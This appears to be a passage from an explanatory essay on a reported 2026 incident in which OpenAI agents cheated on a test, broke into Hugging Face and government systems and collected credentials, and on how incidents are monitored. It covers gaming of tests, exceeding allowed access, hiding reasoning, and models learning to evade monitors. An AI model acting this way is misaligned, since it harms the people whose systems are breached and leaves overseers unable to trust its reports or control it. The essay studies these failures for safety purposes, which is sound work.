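The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone differ by a factor of nearly eight. Making AI more capable therefore doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. But even a low rate produces many cases if people use a model enough. At 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 with cheating.

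A model that seldom cheats on ordinary tasks might still do worse things in other settings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier Astra model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, and every action was simulated. The AISI and Gray Swan results cover different versions of Astra and different kinds of task, so they don't contradict each other. Together they are a reason not to treat a single cheating rate as a measure of a model's safety.

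### Engineering faults or warning shots

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to fairly ordinary causes. One of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards it, which makes the same trick more likely next time. The test also gave agents no good way to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The agents probably learned to communicate in other training, where OpenAI had encouraged teamwork.

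Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses that tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring contributed to the incident, not just the model. OpenAI later found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

On this account, companies can fix the problem by rewarding the right things, letting agents give up and monitoring them properly. Critics doubt that these repairs are enough. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company in July for disclosing some earlier problems and pausing internal use of a model while it built safeguards. But he argued that having fewer incidents doesn't fix the underlying fault if models will still get round their restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task.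 He also complained that people have become numb to such behaviour. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames at least three separate failures on the company's training. The earliest was a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively because OpenAI had trained it on their ratings.

OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which is compatible with the incident having ordinary explanations. The usual argument that people could lose control of AI is that training will reward something slightly different from what developers want, and that a capable system will pursue it past the limits they set. An engineering fault that produces this behaviour is therefore a warning about loss of control. Some agents even stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is close to what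 the theory predicts for systems with almost any goal.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems have long-term plans of their own. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they risked discovery for a score that didn't improve. That risk would have been a strange one for the research model to take if it had been waiting for a chance to take over.

The incident is also better evidence about the danger of AI than about when transformative AI will arrive. Agents in 2023 couldn't have done this, so it shows that AI has passed a certain level of skill and persistence. But AI systems past that level could cause similar incidents every year until companies fix the causes, whether a decisive capability jump is one year away or ten. The incident is therefore not a good warning sign that a jump is imminent.

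### What companies and governments did

OpenAI isolated the research model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning aims or behaviour their developers didn't want. The company paused training of its next major model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. By late August it required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and testing that lets them use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

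It also changed training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a new internal process for staff to raise safety problems. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted more, calling for "radical transparency", including the release of details for others to study and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

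Australia began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read private files and wrote new ones on a government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, Britain's AISI ran a simulated test of the model designed to look for the kind of behaviour seen in the summer's incidents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents involving internal models.

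These are substantial changes at one company and modest ones elsewhere. A warning shot can therefore lead a company to slow down for a while, which sceptics of warning shots might not have expected. But OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in May and acted on most of it only after another company had been attacked.

### When incidents become rarer

Suppose companies find 500 serious incidents in one year and 50 the next. If they catch half of all incidents in both years, the true number has fallen from 1,000 to 100. But the published figures would be the same if the true number were still 1,000 and companies now caught only 5%.

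A clean record also quickly becomes weaker evidence of safety as AI systems get better at hiding dangerous behaviour. Suppose a safe model has a 95% chance of getting through a year of testing without a serious incident, and a dangerous but clumsy one has a 10% chance. A clean year then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 9.5. If the dangerous model is skilful enough to have a 90% chance, the factor is less than 1.06.

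Measuring how much the monitors miss is one way to tell the explanations apart. Testers can stage misconduct and count how often a company notices, and METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. If monitors catch as large a share of the staged cases as before, a fall in real cases is more reassuring. However, staged cases can be only as hard to detect as the people and AI systems designing them can make them.

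The method ecologists use to count animals they can't all see might help estimate how many incidents monitors miss. Suppose one monitor finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second monitor has found half of what the first one found, so if they work independently, it has probably found half of all incidents, and there were about 60. If only five were on both lists, the estimate would be 240. The method would fail if the same trick fooled both monitors, and a capable AI would look for such a trick.

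Models' written reasoning helped investigators a great deal in July, because the agents often described what they were doing and why, but it may become less useful. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit or disguise their reasoning. Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model's network, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. It might be very hard for a model to keep a plan while making its internal activity look innocent, but nobody can yet rely on that.

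How a company reduced its incidents may be the most useful evidence. Removing the reward for cheating takes away the reason to cheat. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it rewards both behaving well and avoiding the monitor, and the company can't tell from that monitor which one the model has learned. It can learn more by keeping a second monitor out of training. If both monitors detect fewer incidents, the model has probably improved, but if only the one used in training does, the model has probably learned to avoid it.
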